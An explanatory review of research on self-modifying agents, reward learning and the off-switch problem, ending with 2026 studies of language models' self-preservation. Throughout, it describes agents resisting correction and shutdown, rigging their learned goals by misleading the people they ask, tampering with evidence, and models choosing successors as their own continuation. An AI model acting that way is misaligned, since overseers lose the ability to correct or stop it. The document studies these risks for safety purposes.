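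Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its beliefs under this proposition, because his framework already includes learning a model of the world from past observations. He says the agent has to learn a better model this way because it can't recognize one by evaluating the future with its current model. Similarly, the car buyer gained nothing by adopting a new credence, but she could gain by conditionalizing on a report.

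This holds whatever the agent's goals are, and some goals give an agent reason to accept changes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar point about the argument that almost any agent will avoid shutdown because it can achieve more while it is running. An agent may have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, staying switched on could serve some goals and harm others. Likewise, an agent that already cared enough about its designers' approval could let them rewrite its utility function, and it would still be judging the change by its present function.

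### Three ways to score a change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show that the conclusion depends on how an agent scores its future. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest score, 1. Suppose its current function scores a win as 1 and anything else as 0. The program has ten games left, and it wins 60 per cent of games with its current function but would win 10 per cent with the new one.

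| Kind of agent | Utility function it uses | Play it expects after the change | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it changes its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | As good as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Careless | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because switching to the constant function is optimal for it in every environment, as Everitt and colleagues prove. The switch is like taking the pill that makes a person rate every outcome at 100. In the worst case they describe, the agent's only aim would then be to survive and keep collecting high scores. In milder cases, it would be indifferent to being shut down.

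The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that the command will change how it plays, so it is indifferent to typing it and may do so by accident. Designers could easily build an agent like this, because the standard model of an agent and its environment assumes that acts affect only the environment. A Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock has also modified itself in this sense.

Only the realistic agent is safe from harmful changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do just as well by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Everitt and colleagues also drop Hibbard's third assumption, so the agent can break ties in any way.

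The theorem assumes that utilities and observations don't depend directly on whether the agent has modified itself. This excludes cases like the owner's bonus, where a rival responds to the manager's new preferences. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with evidence. For example, the chess program might leave its utility function alone but alter the board software to report wins.

Hibbard addresses that second problem by defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one example, an agent observes a variable that may change at random every fourth step, and scores 1 whenever its previous act matches the variable's current value. By observing the variable, it can predict three steps out of four and guess the other, averaging 0.875. If it replaced its observations with more pleasant ones, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5.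 The agent leaves its observations alone because accurate information is useful to it. By the same reasoning, an agent that could already predict its environment perfectly would have no such reason to leave them alone. Hibbard supports the approach with two small examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general.

"Safe" here means safe by the original utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, the realistic agent will resist correction. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more, the agent will prefer to stop learning. A machine whose goal can be corrected therefore needs a different design from one meant to keep its original goal.

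### Agents that optimize imperfectly

No real machine always finds the best act. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) find that an agent that comes close to the best may still be much less safe than a perfect one.

Suppose an agent can get at most 1 unit of utility per step and values each step at 0.9 times the one before, so the most it can expect from any point on is 10. Its first choice, which includes the choice of its next policy, is within 0.01 of the best. A loss that starts 22 steps later counts for about a tenth as much now, so the agent could switch to a policy that will lose about 0.1 from that point on and still be within its margin. Within the same margin, it could lose about 1 from step 44 on, or all 10 from step 66 on. An equally imperfect agent that can't modify itself stays within 0.01 of the best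 at every step.

Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 0.2, however long it runs. Mistaken beliefs and a mistaken discount factor also cause limited losses, though the limits differ. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best according to its slightly wrong functions, and it has no reason to adopt worse ones.

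These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this far. The agent also loses little by its own present standard, because even a total loss after 66 steps counts for less than 0.01 when judged from the first step. The loss matters to designers who care about the distant steps for their own sake and added the discount only to make the calculation manageable.

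### Learning a goal

Designers who can't write down the right utility function could let a machine learn it from people. Suppose the designers want either A or B, and the machine assigns each a probability of one half. Achieving A is worth 10 if they want A, achieving B is worth 4 if they want B, and serving the wrong goal is worth nothing. A machine that has to act without asking should work for A, which has an expected value of 5. If it can ask and get an honest answer, the expected value is half of 10 plus half of 4, or 7. But it might be able to force the answer "A", for instance by misleading the person it asks.

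| What the machine does | Score by the goal it ends up with | Score by its present beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Works for A without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Asks honestly | 7 | 7 |
| Forces the answer "A" | 10 | 5 |
| Arranges to hear the opposite of the truth | 7 | 0 |

If the machine scores its options by the goal it will end up with, it will force the answer. Judged by its present beliefs, forcing the answer is worth no more than not asking, because the machine will work for A even if the designers want B. The forced answer fails Condition M because, given that the machine will be certain of A, its present credence that the designers want A is still one half. The reversed answer also fails, since given that the machine will be certain of A, its present credence that the designers want A is zero. This failure is harder to detect because the machine's average later credence in A is one half, the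 same as now.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that score their plans by the goal they end up with. It calls a learning process riggable if the machine's acts can shift the probability-weighted average of the goals it might learn, as forcing the answer does, and uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the machine doesn't control. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but an unriggable one can still be influenced, as the reversed answer shows. In the paper's example, a coin decides whether a program will play white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals so that its goal will be for the other side to win. Each goal is still as likely as before, but the program gains by swapping because losing a game on purpose is easier than winning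 one.

A riggable process can lead to choices that are bad by every goal in question. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who will become whatever a parent recommends, and who finds it easier to succeed as a banker (worth 10) than as a doctor (worth 1). The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, so the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her and scores 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better by both the banker's goal and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, and that any riggable process would do so under some reassignment of its goals.

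They also trained simple programs on a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step took 0.1 off the score. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the program went to ask her and scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the program avoided them. Until it asked, it counted the money at half its value, so it took the money and scored itself at 4.9. Under the doctor's goal it had scored −0.1 and could have scored 0.9. The answers were certain in advance, so by Good's theorem they had no value as information. They affected what the program did only because hearing one would change the goal used to calculate its score.

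Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to a fact the machine can't affect. A machine that maximizes whatever goal someone writes on a note an hour from now has a reason to write the note itself. If its goal is instead what someone *would* have written had nobody switched the machine on, forging a note gains it nothing. This makes the design less flexible, because the designers would have to define the relevant fact precisely in advance. They think any process people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable.

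### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a machine that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off, because its uncertainty gives it a reason to listen to them. In their game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for a person to approve it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to maximize the person's utility but doesn't know how much the act is worth to her. She does know, and she approves the act exactly when it is worth at least zero to her.

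Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the result with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, a machine, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from avoiding the bookings she would have disliked.

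Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the machine's other options, and that it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the act could be either good or bad for her. They call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem on the value of information, since the machine learns from the person's decision whether the act's utility is above or below zero. The result holds even for a confident machine. If Rob thought the booking was worth between −10 and 90, the expected utility would be 40 for booking at once and 40.5 for asking first.

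The machine's uncertainty is essential once people can make mistakes. If Rob knew exactly what the hotel was worth to Alice, asking her could only introduce errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a machine shouldn't always defer, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Later papers work out when a machine should defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine facing an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

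### Neth's reply

Neth has two objections to the conclusion that uncertain machines will defer. The first is that a machine may not value information. Designers might want it to be cautious about risk, or to use a range of credences where evidence is thin, and agents of both kinds sometimes refuse free information. A machine might also reasonably doubt that it will conditionalize. Exact conditionalization is in general at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, which includes many problems nobody knows how to solve quickly when they are large, so a real machine would probably have to approximate it.

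His second objection applies even if the machine meets all of Good's assumptions. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, and that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because of a bad line, a lie or self-deception. Asking and then doing as she says is worth

0.9 · 45 · (1 − ε) − 0.1 · 5 · ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

Asking is worth less than 40, the value of booking at once, if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. How much error Rob should tolerate depends on how unsure it is. In the earlier version, where the booking might be worth −40, Alice could mislead Rob up to 31 per cent of the time before asking became the worse option.

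Good's theorem still holds in this example, because deferring isn't the same as learning. If ε is 2 per cent, Rob would expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 even after hearing "no", so it would book whatever Alice said, and hearing her answer would neither help nor harm. Deferring commits Rob to booking only if she says yes, which is worth 39.7. In Ahmed and Salow's terms, this is only one of the four ways Rob's act could depend on her answer, and "book either way" is better.

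Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably mistaken, provided Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was supposed to show that a machine would defer even if its designers hadn't specified the right utility function. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs about what people want, the designers have to get those right instead, which Neth presumes is just as hard. He imagines a machine that is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also permanently turn the sky orange. The more confident the machine is, thesmaller the risk of a misleading answer that is enough to make it go ahead without asking.

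In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find that machines that know things people don't sometimes avoid shutdown, even when they are assisting perfectly rational people. For example, a person might reject a hotel because of old reviews when the machine knows that the owners have since renovated it. Letting the two communicate never lowers the utility they can expect together, but limited communication can make the machine defer less often.

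### Evidence from language models

Three studies from 2026 bear on whether trained language models favour keeping their present values. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained copies of five open-weight models to say that "I" refers to one thing, such as the model's weights, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 short training dialogues for each version contained no wishes or value judgments. Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve or reject various replacements. Models that identified with their goal rejected a new goal 8 percentage points more often than the original models, and models that identified with their preferences rejected new preferences 24 points more often. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that resistance to an upgrade fell by 8.7 points in standard models and 16.5 in reasoning models when the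 prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the same model. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred as stated values in all six models, and persisted even in a run with more than 100 revisions. Stroganov measured what the prompts said and Hao and Ho measured answers to hypothetical questions, so neither study shows what the models would do.

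These results fit the theory only in part. A realistic agent protects its goal because a successor with a different goal would serve the present one less well. It needn't care whether the successor counts as itself. In line with this, Hao and Ho's goal-identified models agreed to be shut down in 95 per cent of responses when an identical copy would take over their work, but in only 52 per cent when the replacement was an unrelated model. But such an agent should reject a new goal whatever it takes "I" to mean, whereas the models' answers changed with what they had learned to say about themselves.

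It is also unclear whether a language model has a utility function. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which three of thirteen models usually kept working on a task after a warning that continuing would trigger their shutdown. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this behaviour to 2 per cent or less in two of the three, but only to 72 per cent in the other. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated it in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. If a model stops resisting when the instructions are clearer, a misunderstanding of what the user wanted is a more likely explanation than a fixed preference for staying switched on. Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task.

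The theorems therefore apply to such models at best approximately, and Tětek and colleagues showed that an approximate optimizer can lose the guarantee that a perfect one has. Developers also usually decide how a model's values will change, so the model has no choice to which the rule could apply. It would have such a choice if it helped to build its successor. When Hao and Ho asked models to configure a more capable successor, the original models chose to make it follow the operator, the party in charge of the system, in 96 per cent of responses. Models that identified with their goal made that choice in 46 per cent of responses, and in 44 per cent they chose to train the successor as their own continuation.
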